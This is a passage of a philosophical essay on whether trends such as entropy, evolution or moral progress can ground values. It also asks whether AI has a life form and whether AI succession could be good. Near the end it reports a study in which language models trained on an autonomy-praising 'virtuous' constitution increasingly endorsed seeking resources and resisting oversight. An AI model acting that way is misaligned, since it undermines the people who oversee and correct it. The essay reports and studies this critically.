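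3. If people can resist it, they need a reason to side with it, and its existence is not a reason.
4. So a trend alone does not tell anyone what to do.

Someone who holds as a basic moral principle that we ought to side with trends will deny line 3, and the dilemma does not refute her. The dilemma works best against writers who appeal to physics hoping to avoid relying on a moral principle, because the more their trend resembles a law of physics, the less difference it makes whether anyone follows it.

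Mill thought the bad advice to follow nature had a sensible idea behind it, that people should *study* nature. A man who carries a candle into a gunpowder store would be safer if he knew how gunpowder behaves. But this knowledge is useful for any purpose, whether he wants to protect the store or blow it up.

### Speeding up a tendency

The best reply to the dilemma is that many tendencies fall between its two halves. A cut on the hand tends to heal by itself, but it heals faster if someone cleans it. Similarly, an accelerationist can say that the universe will produce more entropy in any case, but that people can affect how soon.

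A law can fix the direction of a process without fixing its speed, as the second law of thermodynamics does. At room temperature and pressure, carbon is more stable as graphite than as diamond, yet diamond changes so slowly that no one will see it happen in a lifetime. A law that leaves the speed open gives no reason to prefer a higher speed, since entropy rises whether the process is fast or slow. Chemists study the speed of reactions separately, under the name of kinetics, and they do not assume that faster is better. A gallon of gasoline can drive a car for thirty miles if it burns gradually in the engine, but it can blow up a garage if it burns all at once.

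A doctor can speed up or slow down tendencies such as healing or the growth of a tumor, and she decides which to do by what is good for the patient. The reply therefore shows only that people have a choice about the tendency, so at line 3 the accelerationist still has to add that faster is better.

### The arithmetic of dissipation

Suppose she does add it, and says that the more energy we dissipate, the better. We can then work out what she should recommend.

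Outside the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square meter that faces it. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with an area of about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square meters:

1,361 × 1.28 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts

Humanity uses roughly 6.2 × 10²⁰ joules of energy a year, and a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds:

6.2 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.2 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10¹³ watts

The Earth reflects about 30 percent of its sunlight back into space, where the light keeps most of its capacity to do work. The rest becomes heat at roughly the temperature of the Earth's surface and air, as burned fuel does, so it is fair to compare the two. If the Earth reflected 29 percent instead of 30, the extra heat would be

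0.01 × 1.7 × 10¹⁷ = 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts

which is about 85 times as much as all human energy use. Spread over the whole globe, it comes to more than three watts per square meter. That is nearly the heating that climate scientists expect from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

A consistent maximizer of dissipation would therefore care more about dark surfaces than about technology. Desert sand reflects perhaps 35 percent of sunlight, and black paint about 5 percent. Sunlight in the Sahara averages around 260 watts per square meter over day and night, so painting a square meter of sand black would add nearly 80 watts of heat. Painting 13 square kilometers would add about as much heat as a data center that uses a billion watts. The maximizer should also welcome the melting of Arctic sea ice, since open water is much darker than ice.

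She has a good answer if she takes a longer view. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth catches less than one part in two billion of it. A civilization that surrounded the Sun with collectors would dissipate vastly more energy than a fully painted Sahara. Even a small chance of such a civilization might therefore outweigh everything we could do on Earth, which gives her a reason to keep people alive and inventing.

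Her arithmetic is right, but it makes intelligence valuable only as a way to get the collectors built. Once they were in place, the minds that had built them could die out without lowering total dissipation. If mindless machines could spread black dust around the Sun a century sooner, she should prefer the machines. She must also decide whether she wants a high rate of dissipation or a large total. Burning a barrel of oil this year rather than next raises this year's rate but leaves the total the same, so someone who cares about the total has no reason to hurry.

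Figures on this scale may make ordinary human concerns look petty. Mill thought that hurricanes and the solar system impress us by their size, and that the awe we feel is closer to terror than to admiration for excellence. We can feel this awe just as strongly toward a power that does harm.

Few accelerationists would choose the black dust. They probably began by admiring science and invention, noticed that inventive societies use a lot of energy, and came to treat energy use as the goal. A school can make the same mistake when it adopts test scores as a sign of learning and then cancels science lessons for test practice.

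### Good and bad products of one process

The indiscriminateness objection concerns what a process produces, whether or not anyone can change its speed. Its general form is:

1. If being a product of some process made a thing good, all the products of that process would be good.
2. The process produces some things that are not good.
3. So being a product of that process does not make anything good.

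Huxley argued that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Mill had already made a broader version of this argument. He pointed out that nearly everything people are imprisoned for doing to one another happens constantly in nature, since starvation, disease and storms kill people and destroy their property. He asked, "If not all things, why anything?" If the fact that something happens in nature were a reason to do it, people would also have a reason to kill and to destroy property.

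Evolution supplies many examples. The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse (1986) observed that venereal diseases were thriving while the great apes were close to extinction, and asked whether gonorrhea was really superior to the chimpanzee. More than 99 percent of the species that ever lived are probably extinct. Selection also operates among the cells of a single body. Cells that divide faster and escape the body's controls leave more descendants, and the result is cancer. One cancer that spreads between dogs during mating descends from the cells of a dog that lived thousands of years ago.

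Some of Mill's contemporaries answered that natural evils serve good ends. Mill replied that even if they do, nobody thinks we would serve those ends by starting plagues ourselves. He also doubted that anyone really believed their claim, since a believer would have to consider it impious to cure a toothache or put up an umbrella.

The objection still allows people to learn from nature. *On the Nature of "Nature"* argues that critics misuse Mill's essay when they cite it against the idea that nature can guide or inspire people at all. A woman may learn patience by watching a heron wait for prey, but the heron also swallows frogs alive, and she needs some standard besides its behavior to decide which of its behaviors to imitate.

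A defender can also accept that the tumor is good. More plausibly, she can say that line 1 misrepresents her, because she values the *direction* of evolution, not everything it produces. A river flows to the sea even though some of its water swirls backward behind rocks. Her answer depends on whether parasites and tumors are side effects of a process that leads somewhere else.

### Lankester on degeneration

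The British zoologist E. Ray Lankester took up the biological half of this problem in a public lecture at Sheffield in 1879. In *Degeneration* (1880), he wrote that naturalists had assumed natural selection either made organisms more elaborate or left them as they were. He argued that it could also make them simpler, as they adapted to a simpler way of life and lost organs they no longer needed.

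His clearest case was *Sacculina*, a relative of shrimps and barnacles. It hatches as a swimming larva with three pairs of limbs, as some shrimps do. The young shrimp then grows more limbs and a jointed body, but *Sacculina* attaches itself to a crab and becomes a bag of eggs that draws food from the crab through rootlike threads. A barnacle also begins as a swimmer, then glues its head to a piece of wood, loses the use of its eyes, and spends the rest of its life kicking food into its mouth. The adult looks so little like a crustacean that the French naturalist Georges Cuvier classed barnacles with snails and mussels.

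An adult sea squirt is a leathery, bottle-shaped animal that pumps water through itself. In some species, the young look like tadpoles, with gill slits, a nerve cord along the back, a simple eye inside the brain, and a stiff rod like the beginnings of a backbone. Lankester concluded that sea squirts descend from animals related to our own ancestors. As it matures, the young sea squirt fixes its head to a rock and loses its tail and eye.

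Lankester thought animals usually become simpler when new conditions make food and safety easy to get. Parasites are the most obvious example, but he described others, such as a green flatworm that feeds partly on sunlight and has a much reduced gut.

Part of Lankester's evidence relied on the theory that a developing animal repeats the forms of its ancestors, which biologists no longer accept as a general law. They also reject some of his examples, such as corals. But barnacles are certainly crustaceans, and genetic comparisons suggest that sea squirts are the closest living relatives of animals with backbones. His main point has held up. Selection made the barnacle's ancestors simpler, and other animals more complex, because the change helped them leave offspring in the conditions they faced. The defender compares such cases to eddies in a river, whose water still reaches the sea, but *Sacculina*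 is not on its way to becoming anything more elaborate.

The word "degeneration", like "higher", expresses a judgment as well as a change. A *Sacculina* without legs is not defective, since it doesn't need to move around. Lankester relied on the double meaning when he wrote about people. He claimed that the Fuegians, the Bushmen and the Aboriginal Australians had degenerated from more cultivated ancestors, but he offered no evidence comparable to the sea squirt's tadpole larva.

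He thought Europeans, too, were "as likely to degenerate as to progress". That is too strong, because his examples show only that decline is possible. He feared that people might give up reason for comfort and superstition, as the young sea squirt loses its eye, and he urged them to prevent this by cultivating science. He did not suggest that ignorance would become good if evolution led to it.

### Many trends in one history

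The defender may concede that evolution has produced both simplicity and complexity, and say that she sides with complexity. She then has to explain why she chose that trend. The same history usually contains many trends, depending on what one measures, over what period, and in which population:

| What varies | One trend | A contrary trend |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The world's population has more than tripled since 1950 | The number of births per woman has fallen by more than half since 1950 |
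| Time span | The Earth has cooled over the past 50 million years | The Earth has warmed over the past 20,000 years |
| Population | The number of city dwellers worldwide has multiplied since 1950 | Detroit has lost nearly two thirds of its residents since 1950 |

All of these statements are accurate and fair. A minister who wants to further a historical trend could cite the first row to encourage large families or to discourage them. A mayor of Detroit could read the third row as a reason to build houses or to tear them down, so she will do better to ask what the people of Detroit need.

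The defender might look for a rule that selects a trend without relying on her values. She could choose the trend that has lasted longest, but that would be the expansion and cooling of the universe, which has gone on for nearly 14 billion years. She could choose the one that involves the most matter, but the conversion of hydrogen into helium inside stars involves far more than anything living things have done. If she chose the most recent trend, she would have to change her values whenever the birth rate started to rise or fall. Each rule is neutral enough, but hardly anyone would want to live by the result. If she rejects the cooling of the universe because nobody benefits from it, she is choosing by benefit rather than by duration.

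Mill wrote that people treat some parts of nature as signs of where everything is meant to go, and that they select those parts "according to the speaker's predilections". He thought such arguments seldom persuaded anyone to approve of something, but greatly comforted those who already did. Sumner, for example, found competition in nature and Kropotkin found cooperation, and each cited what he found for the politics he favored.

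### Gewirth's problem of specificity

In 1986 the philosopher Alan Gewirth raised what he called the problem of specificity against Richards, who had argued that human beings ought to promote the good of their community because evolution made them altruistic. According to *Justification Through Biological Faith*, Richards's reply to his critics, Gewirth objected that evolution also accounts for murderous impulses. If the same cause explains both moral and immoral acts, it does not explain why an act is one rather than the other.

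The same generality is a problem for anyone who wants advice. Gewirth held that an account of moral action must answer "Who does What to Whom, and Why?" To tell a person her duty, we need to know, for example, whether she owes help to strangers or only to her relatives. The statement that human beings evolved by natural selection is true in either case. Another critic, William Hughes, objected that in a society whose members disagree about what is good, even the instruction to be altruistic leads to inconsistent judgments and cannot guide action.

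Richards answered Gewirth by describing the causes more precisely. He argued that moral acts come from altruistic motives that selection among relatives and groups has formed, together with beliefs about what helps the community and an intention to act on them. Murderous impulses, he said, come from other selection pressures. This is a fair reply to the complaint about explanation. A doctor can likewise explain both health and disease by biology if she names a different process for each.

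Richards concedes much more in his reply to Hughes, where he wrote that he did not intend to provide a list of dos and don'ts. In his view, evolution supplies the urge to protect the community, while culture and reasoning determine who belongs to it and what would protect it. Two people who disagree about abortion may both be acting morally, because one counts the fetus as a member of the community and the other doesn't. He even allowed that an Inca priest who sacrificed a girl each year to benefit the community could be very good, because his intentions were good.

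Richards could reply that any general moral theory needs facts before it can settle a case, but a utilitarian who knew every relevant fact about the Inca sacrifice would have a verdict on it. A follower of Richards's theory could learn from the facts that the sacrifice did not help the harvest, but would still not know whether the girl's interests should have counted as much as everyone else's. The selection that Richards describes would probably have favored concern for relatives and neighbors over concern for outsiders. If we took our answer from evolution, it would therefore be specific enough to guide us, but Richards and most other people would reject it.

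Richards also used a more general rule that anything fundamentally of a certain kind ought to act accordingly. Since evolution made us moral beings, he argued, we ought to act morally. But evolution also made us spiteful, and our origins do not show which trait is fundamental.

### Narrowing the trend

Defenders can answer both objections by narrowing the trend they think deserves our support to the growth of intelligence or cooperation, rather than evolution or dissipation as a whole. For example, when critics ask supporters of e/acc whether they should also stop fighting viruses, some answer that the aim is to expand life, and that a virus that wiped out humanity would set life back.

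A narrower trend gives more definite advice, and it rules out the black paint and the gonorrhea. But it still includes things most people would want to exclude, such as the intelligence a swindler needs and the cooperation of companies that secretly agree to raise the price of insulin. So the defender narrows the trend again, perhaps to cooperation that doesn't harm outsiders. Each time, she removes the cases she already considers bad. She ends up with a good description of something worth having, but she reached it by judging the cases, not by examining the trend more closely.

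Imagining the trend reversed is one way to test whether it still contributes anything. Suppose biologists found good evidence that human intelligence was declining because people who thought less had more children. A defender who responded by supporting schools would show that she valued intelligence whichever way evolution was going. If she concluded instead that stupidity had become good, the trend would be the source of her values, but few people would agree with her. Lankester's fear for the future of reason shows that he, like the defender who supports schools, valued intelligence whatever the trend.

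*Evolution to Autonomy* cites the historian Paul Farber's complaint that evolutionary ethics lacks an independent justification for its values and for any duty to comply with them. The article suggests that such doubts owe too much to Hume, who modeled his philosophy on Newton's physics, and that relativity, quantum theory and the study of complex systems have since changed how we understand the world. These developments did change physics, and they may reveal trends toward intelligence or cooperation that nobody in Hume's time could have suspected. But people would still have to decide whether to promote those trends, and Mill's dilemma applies whether or not Newton was right.

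Once someone has decided that a thing is worth promoting, its trend can help her decide where to put her effort, though it may point in the opposite direction from trend-to-value arguments. A charity that wants to preserve languages would waste its money on English, which is spreading without help. It might do a great deal for a language with thirty elderly speakers if some of their grandchildren want to learn it. If none do, the charity may do better to pay for recordings.

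## Natural goodness and the standing of successor minds

Someone who gives up on deriving values from trends can still look for them in nature. The main current attempt is the English philosopher Philippa Foot's account of natural goodness, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. On this view, a living thing is good or defective by the standard of its own life form. A gardener who says that a rose has weak roots is judging it, yet she seems to be stating a fact about the plant, and she needs no opinion about how roses are evolving. Foot thought that moral judgments about people have the same structure.

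### Good what?

The view starts from Peter Geach's argument in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" works grammatically more like "big" than like "red". If I can see that a distant object is red, and a color-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together we know that it is a red car. But we couldn't discover that it is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car. The standard for "good" depends on the noun, as it does for "big", since a big flea is not a big animal. Geach concluded that nothing is simply good or bad, only "a good or bad so-and-so".

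The standard can vary without being a matter of taste. Geach compared "good" to "the square of". No single multiplier turns every number into its square, but every number has a definite square. Likewise, a good knife and a good stomach do different things, but anyone who knows what knives and stomachs are for can tell good ones from bad.

If Geach was right, anyone who claims that what history tends toward is good has to say what it is a good example of. Calling it "a good event" is not enough, because he thought the word "event" too empty to set a standard. His example was the murder of Caesar, which harmed Caesar as an organism but served his wish to be worshipped as a god. Caesar's killers acted well or badly in committing it, but Geach thought it senseless to ask whether the murder was a good event.

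Many philosophers find this too strong. A person can think a nuclear missile is a terrible thing and still admit that it is an excellent missile. Cosker-Rowland (2016) counts Geach and Foot among several philosophers who deny that anything is good without qualification, and the dispute continues. But Foot's account of plants and animals needs only the modest claim that the standard for "good" often depends on the noun it describes.

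### How a life form sets a standard

Foot took her account of living things from her student Michael Thompson, who studied sentences such as "the wolf hunts in packs". Such sentences, familiar from field guides and nature documentaries, describe how a kind of creature lives. Thompson calls them natural-historical judgments. They can be true even if most members of the kind don't do what they describe. For example, the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, although most mayflies die long before they can breed.

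Thompson argues that whenever we describe something as alive, we rely on an idea of what kind of organism it is. His example in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness* is cell division, which is how a bacterium reproduces but only part of how a condor grows. We can't tell which of these is happening unless we know what kind of organism we are looking at.

A judgment about the kind then gives a standard for its members:

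1. The wolf hunts in packs.
2. This wolf does not hunt with its pack.
3. So this wolf is defective in that respect.

Foot added that a trait sets a standard only if it plays a part in the creature's life. A blue tit without the usual blue patch on its head can live as well as any other, so lacking the patch is not a defect. Schwartz (2017), in *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation*, explains that for Foot a feature is good if some aspect of the organism's life requires it. Pack hunting meets this condition because wolves need one another to bring down an elk. A wolf that shares the meat without joining the hunt is therefore defective, even if it eats well.

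In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse listed four ends that traits can serve. A plant's traits serve two of them, its own survival and the continuation of its species. Animals that can feel have a third end, the enjoyment and freedom from pain characteristic of their kind, and social animals have a fourth, the good functioning of the group. She thought we can ask whether a human trait such as honesty serves these four ends, provided we remember that humans can also reason about how to live.

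### From the wolf to the broken promise

Foot took one of her examples from Kropotkin's memoirs. The explorer Nicholas Miklouho-Maclay had a servant who feared cameras and had taken the job on condition that Maclay never photograph him. Once, while the servant was asleep, Maclay badly wanted a picture of him for his research. The servant would never have known, but Maclay remembered his promise and did not take the picture.

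On Foot's view, the reasoning from the human life form to the vice that Maclay avoided goes roughly like this:

1. Human beings live by cooperating, often for years, with people they can neither watch nor force.
2. So they need to be able to rely on one another's word, as wolves need to hunt together.
3. A person who breaks his word whenever he can do so safely lacks something that human life requires.
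4. What he lacks is a proper response to a reason, because he does not treat having promised as a reason to act.
5. A defect of this kind is a defect of the will, and defects of the will are vices.

Line 4 separates the man from the wolf. Foot wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, that animals go for the good thing they see, whereas "human beings go for what they see as good", a difference she called a "sea change". A man who forgets his promises because of a brain injury also has a defect, but we don't blame him, since nothing is wrong with his will.

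The servant needed an employer who would keep his word while the servant slept. Someone who keeps only the promises that others can check does not meet that need, even if, as a critic may object, one secret photograph would have left the practice of promising intact.

### A standard without a direction

Spencer called conduct good when it was more evolved, so long as life was worth living. Foot's standard is what a form of life *is*, regardless of what came before it or will come after it. If natural selection began to favor swindlers because they had more children, Foot would not have to judge swindling more favorably, as long as people still needed to trust one another. This would be true even if most people became swindlers, because natural-historical judgments do not depend on how many individuals fit them.

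Her view also explains why Lankester's parasite *Sacculina* is not defective for lacking legs. Living without them is normal for its kind, so a *Sacculina* would be defective if it kept its legs and never attached itself to a crab.

Life forms change, and *Changing Our Nature* (2023) argues that an ethics of natural goodness does not need a fixed human nature. If our distant descendants no longer had to rely on one another's word, keeping promises might no longer be a virtue for them. That would not make them better than us, because they would be living by a different standard.

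### Infanticide as a function

The philosopher William FitzPatrick raised a biological objection in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000). Biologists usually explain a trait by its effect on the reproduction of the animal's ancestors, and many such traits don't benefit the animal's companions. Bull elephant seals' huge bodies help them fight over females, and they sometimes crush pups while fighting. Male langurs kill their rivals' infants. If biological function sets the standard, a langur that spares the infants is defective, and a person who resists some equally ugly inherited tendency may be defective too.

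Part of the reply is that standards apply only within a life form, so nothing about langurs shows how people should behave. This is correct, but it does not address ugly human tendencies. It would not help, for example, if biologists found that selection had favored men who neglect their stepchildren.

Foot would answer that reproductive success does not determine what is good for human beings. She thought being unable to have children is a defect, but choosing not to have them need not be one, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". Thompson likewise denies that natural-historical judgments are claims about natural selection. So neglect would not be part of living well as a human being just because it once helped men leave descendants.

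This protects the view but reduces the role of biology. Something has to explain why keeping promises belongs in the description of good human life and neglecting stepchildren does not. Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, opposes an "exaggerated empiricism" about such knowledge and thinks we do not learn what human life is solely by observing people, the way we might learn about finches. Critics will suspect that we judge first and write the description to match, much as defenders of a trend narrow it until it includes only what they admire.

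That suspicion is fair in some cases, and the view is most convincing when the need is plain. An anthropologist with no moral opinions could confirm that people need to rely on one another's word. But she could not confirm that human beings are meant to marry for life, because she would find that people manage to live by several arrangements.

### The rational wolf

In his 1995 essay "Two Sorts of Naturalism", the philosopher John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason. It knows that wolves need to hunt together, but it can now ask why *it* should join in, since an elk's kick can break a wolf's jaw and there may be meat to share even if it stays behind. Its question resembles Moore's open question, because the wolf can know everything about what wolves need and still wonder what to do.

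Geach accepted that "Why should I?" deserves an answer and thought the only relevant answer appeals to something the questioner wants. He believed that everyone wants to act well, because nobody can avoid choosing how to act. But a burglar also has to choose how to act, and he may care only about opening the safe.

Foot gave a better answer in her late work, where she challenged the wolf's assumption that a reason must appeal to its own desires or interests. She had once held such a theory herself, but gave it up after the philosopher Warren Quinn pointed out that the theory would make it rational for people with cruel desires to pursue them efficiently. She discussed a farm boy from the Sudetenland who refused to join the SS and wrote to his family that he would rather die than stain his conscience with its deeds. Foot thought his choice was rational, and that any theory of rationality that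 could not explain why was mistaken.

Foot's defenders conclude that human nature determines what counts as reasoning well, but does not directly determine what we should do. Reasoning well as a human being includes giving weight to promises and to other people's needs. By a similar standard for wolves, a wolf that considered only its own interests would be reasoning badly.

The wolf could still reply that it does not care about reasoning well. But a heavy smoker can say that she does not care about her health, and few people conclude that she has no reason to stop. Foot's answer is not guaranteed to motivate anyone, but neither is any other theory of reasons.

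### Is the biology out of date?

Philosophers of biology such as Tim Lewens and Jay Odenbaugh doubt that the view fits modern science. Biologists now treat a species as a varied population that changes over time and explain many traits by the spread of genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that biologists themselves presuppose life forms, because they could not otherwise identify anything as eating or growing.

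The reply shows that we need a description of how a kind of creature lives, but not how to choose between competing descriptions. Male side-blotched lizards come in three types. Orange-throated males hold large territories, blue-throated males guard their mates, and yellow-throated males sneak into other males' territories to breed. Biologists regard all three as successful strategies, so it would be odd to call the sneaks defective. Someone could similarly say that the human life form includes an honest majority and a minority of cheats who do well at the majority's expense. To reject that description, Foot would have to point out that cheats take advantage of people who need to trust them, which is a good reason to condemn cheating but draws on ethics more than zoology.

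### An artifact with a maker's purpose

Foot wrote about living things, and AI systems may have no life form at all. Ethics in AI's *Why AI Needs Aristotle* denies that any AI system now or in the foreseeable future shares our nature. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) follows Aristotle in holding that artifacts, unlike organisms, have no inner principle and depend on the craft that put them together. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within objectives people programmed. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that virtue is always relative to an end, and that people assign present systems most of their ends, such as helpfulness and safety.

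On this account, a good AI is good in the way a good carburetor is, because it does what people want it to do. However well it performs, that gives nobody a reason to let it take humanity's place. Even if a developer built an AI for that purpose and it succeeded superbly, we could call it good without commending it, just as Geach observed that we can call a man a good burglar without commending him.

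It is less clear that being an artifact prevents something from having a good of its own. Thompson accepted a version of this idea when he held that an exact physical copy of him, assembled by lightning out of swamp muck, would have no life form and would not even be alive. But most people who saw the copy bleeding would call an ambulance. Similarly, if a machine could suffer, its having been built would be a poor reason to ignore its suffering.

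### A form of its own

An AI might instead have a life form that nobody has described yet. In *Artificial Forms of Life*, Sunday Grève (2023) treats the question of whether "strong" AI is possible as essentially whether there can be an artificial form of life. Biology does not settle this, because biologists still have no agreed definition of life, as *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* in The New Atlantis reports.

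If an AI had its own form, its maker's purpose would no longer set the standard for judging it. Thompson made this point about animals. Even if God had created a species to provide plenty of pink fur along a river in Pennsylvania, that purpose would not change what the organs did for the animal.

Hursthouse's four ends are hard to apply to such a being. If engineers delete a program from one computer and run it on another, it is unclear whether the program has survived. An AI without feelings would have no pleasure to seek, although *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that it could still aim to learn, develop its abilities or help the needy. *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* predicts that a strong AI's virtues would differ greatly from ours because its body, needs and sense of time would be different.

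Those virtues might not suit us. Thompson allows that there could be creatures whose only form of practical reasoning is finding means to what they want. An AI of that kind could break a promise to us without being defective by its own standard. It could be a good specimen of its kind and still harm us, as a healthy malaria parasite does.

Some recent experiments test what happens when developers give an AI an Aristotelian ideal. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution, a written set of principles for training, which says that each agent's good lies in performing its role excellently. The constitution tells the AI to treat instructions as matters for judgment, and it praises helping people only to the extent that doing so exercises the AI's own virtues.

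Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on three such constitutions. One described a virtuous agent with autonomy and self-worth, one described a subordinate agent based partly on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, and one was a general "helpful and harmless" code. With more training, the virtuous models increasingly endorsed and displayed behavior that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as seeking resources and resisting oversight. They were also especially good at refusing to help with weapons or misinformation. The subordinate models showed the least of this dangerous behavior but were the easiest for users to misuse.

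These results do not show what is good for an AI. Del Pinal and colleagues based their virtuous constitution on theories of how rational agents in general flourish, which philosophers developed by thinking about people. If an AI has its own form, independence may not be part of its good, just as flying is not part of ours. But the experiments suggest that a machine trained to admire human self-reliance will be harder to control, which is a practical reason not to assume that our virtues will suit it.

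### Made descendants

Natural goodness could also bear on AI through *human* virtue. Human children are helpless for years, so caring for the next generation is part of living well, and a parent who doesn't care for their children is defective. Some successionists regard AI systems as our offspring. If they are right, perhaps good human beings should care for AI systems too.

Care often extends beyond our own offspring. Adoptive parents love children unrelated to them, and a kind farmer looks after a lame dog. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* that artificial beings would matter no less for owing their existence to us, and that their makers may have special obligations to them, as parents do to a child. So if people build a machine that has needs, neglecting it could be a human vice.

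But caring for a newcomer does not require us to give up our place to it. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, so its parental care, though vigorous, benefits the wrong bird. Parents who adopt a child do not throw out their other children, and if they did, they would be failing at the virtue that successionists invoke. Hursthouse's second end, the continuation of the species, also counts against replacement, because an AI that replaced humanity would not continue the human species.

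### No ranking between forms

On the natural goodness view, a horse or an oak is good by the standard of its own form. A vet can say that one horse is sounder than another, and a forester can compare two oaks, but the view has no standard for ranking a sound horse against a sound oak. It therefore cannot show that an excellent AI would be better than an excellent human being, or that humans should give way to it.

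A successionist might reply that humans and AIs both belong to the wider kind "rational beings", and that an AI could be a better one. Thompson would object that standards of practical reasoning, like standards of eyesight, differ from one form to another. An eagle sees much farther than a person, but a person with ordinary eyesight has nothing wrong with her eyes. An AI can certainly be a better mathematician than a human, because mathematics has its own standard that applies to both, but being better at mathematics would not entitle the AI to take humanity's place.

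Anyone who believes, as Moore did, that some things are good without qualification could still rank whole forms by how much of that goodness they contain. But that ranking would not follow from natural goodness, so it would need a separate defense.

The view does not rank AI lower either. A machine that never feels hunger or grief is not a defective human being. How people should treat it depends partly on whether anything can go well or badly for it, which is separate from whether it is a good specimen of its kind. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, distinguishes being good of a kind from being good *for* someone, and gives priority to the latter. A carburetor can be excellent although nothing is good for it, and a sick dog can suffer even though it is a poor specimen.

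Geach's treatment of Caesar's murder also applies to succession. A forcible takeover by machines would be a bad thing to happen to human beings, whatever it did for the machines, and the people who knowingly arranged it would have acted very badly. On his view, people can try to stop it without first settling whether it would be a good event for the universe.

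## Trends as evidence about value rather than its source

Trends may have a modest use in ethics as signs of what is good, even though Foot's account of natural goodness doesn't need them. A thermometer reading of 40 °C does not make a child ill, but it gives her parents reason to think she is. Similarly, someone can reject the idea that evolution "generates value", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy ascribes to Spencer, and still think the worldwide turn against slavery is evidence that slavery is wrong. Moore allowed for signs of this kind, provided we first check them against cases we can already judge.

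### Huemer on liberal values

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the American philosopher Michael Huemer uses a trend to defend moral realism, which he understands as the view that people know some objective moral truths. He argues that the world has become more liberal because liberalism is correct. By "liberalism" he means the broad view that people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong.

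Most past societies rejected this outlook. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery, which Aristotle defended, is now illegal in every country. By modern standards, no country was a democracy in 1800, and about half were by 2010. Torture, dueling, conquest and racial segregation have also lost respectability. Huemer thinks so many changes in one direction, in so many countries, cannot be a coincidence.

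Huemer argues that reason gives people some access to moral truth, as it does to mathematics, but that emotion and custom bias their judgment. A few people in each society are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of its errors. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions, but not atheists, because he thought an oath could not bind them. Once Locke's view was common, reformers could go further. Huemer adds that reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so their small corrections accumulate.

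He does not claim that the injustice of slavery physically caused its abolition. He claims that it made abolition predictable:

1. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

The history alone cannot establish line 1, because a believer in the divine right of kings would read the same history as a decline. Huemer infers line 1 as the best explanation of the trend, and he compares ethics with science. Ancient Egyptians believed that the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, but astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree about how it formed. The strength of Huemer's inference depends on how poorly rival explanations account for the trend.

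Genetic evolution does a poor job of explaining the spread of liberal values. If these values had always helped people reproduce, they should have become common long ago. If they never helped, evolution explains the earlier cruelty but not the change. And if they began to help only recently, the change happened too fast to be genetic. White Americans, for example, gave up segregation for reasons other than segregationists having fewer children.

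### Wright on growing cooperation

The American journalist Robert Wright found a different trend in *Nonzero* (2000), the growth of non-zero-sum games. In these games, such as trade, both players can gain, whereas in a zero-sum game such as poker, one player wins what another loses. Wright described how Shoshone families in the deserts of the American West, who usually foraged separately, joined forces to drive rabbits into nets too large for one family to manage. He argued that inventions such as writing and money created more opportunities for mutual gain, and that groups that took them outcompeted those that did not. Villages grew into states, and states into a world economy. He saw a similar direction in biology, where single cells gave rise to animals made of cooperating cells.

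Wright thought that this direction was some evidence, though not proof, of a purpose behind the process. But his explanation weakens that evidence. If mutual gain and competition are enough to produce larger societies, we should expect larger societies with or without a purpose. Wright can ask why the world has laws that make cooperation so likely, but nobody knows how often a universe without a purpose would have such laws. The book *Moral Teleology* also defends a moderate belief in direction, but it explains moral progress by cultural evolution and rejects moral realism.

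The growth of cooperation is better evidence for a weaker conclusion, that cooperation usually benefits the people who take part, though it may not benefit anyone else. If two gangs stop fighting and divide a city between them, both gain, but the shopkeepers are worse off.

Wright also argued that trade makes people more considerate, and joked that one reason not to bomb Japan is that the Japanese built his minivan. Respect for foreigners may well spread this way, but a person who respects them because they are useful to him has not discovered that they matter.

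### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The American philosopher Sharon Street developed the best-known argument that our values would look much as they do whether or not they were true. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) addresses realists who think that truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes. She first claims that natural selection has strongly influenced what we value. Creatures that took a threat to their lives as a reason to seek it out would have died, for example by running off cliffs. Selection influenced our considered judgments indirectly, by giving our ancestors basic tendencies, such as the pull toward feeding their young, from which those judgments grew. Street then asks realists how selective pressures are related to moral truth.

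A realist may say that selection's influence on our values is unrelated to the truth about what is valuable. In that case, Street argues, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Realists can answer that reflection lets us correct our values. Street replies that we can test a value only against other values we hold, and if selection distorted those too, we can't rely on reflection to correct the distortion.

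A realist may say that selection favored ancestors who could recognize moral truths. The British philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that humans might have been selected for responding to reasons, as giraffes were for their long necks. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Parents who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants. This explanation holds whether or not the judgment is true. It also explains why people readily treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, a tendency that few realists would attribute to recognizing moral truths.

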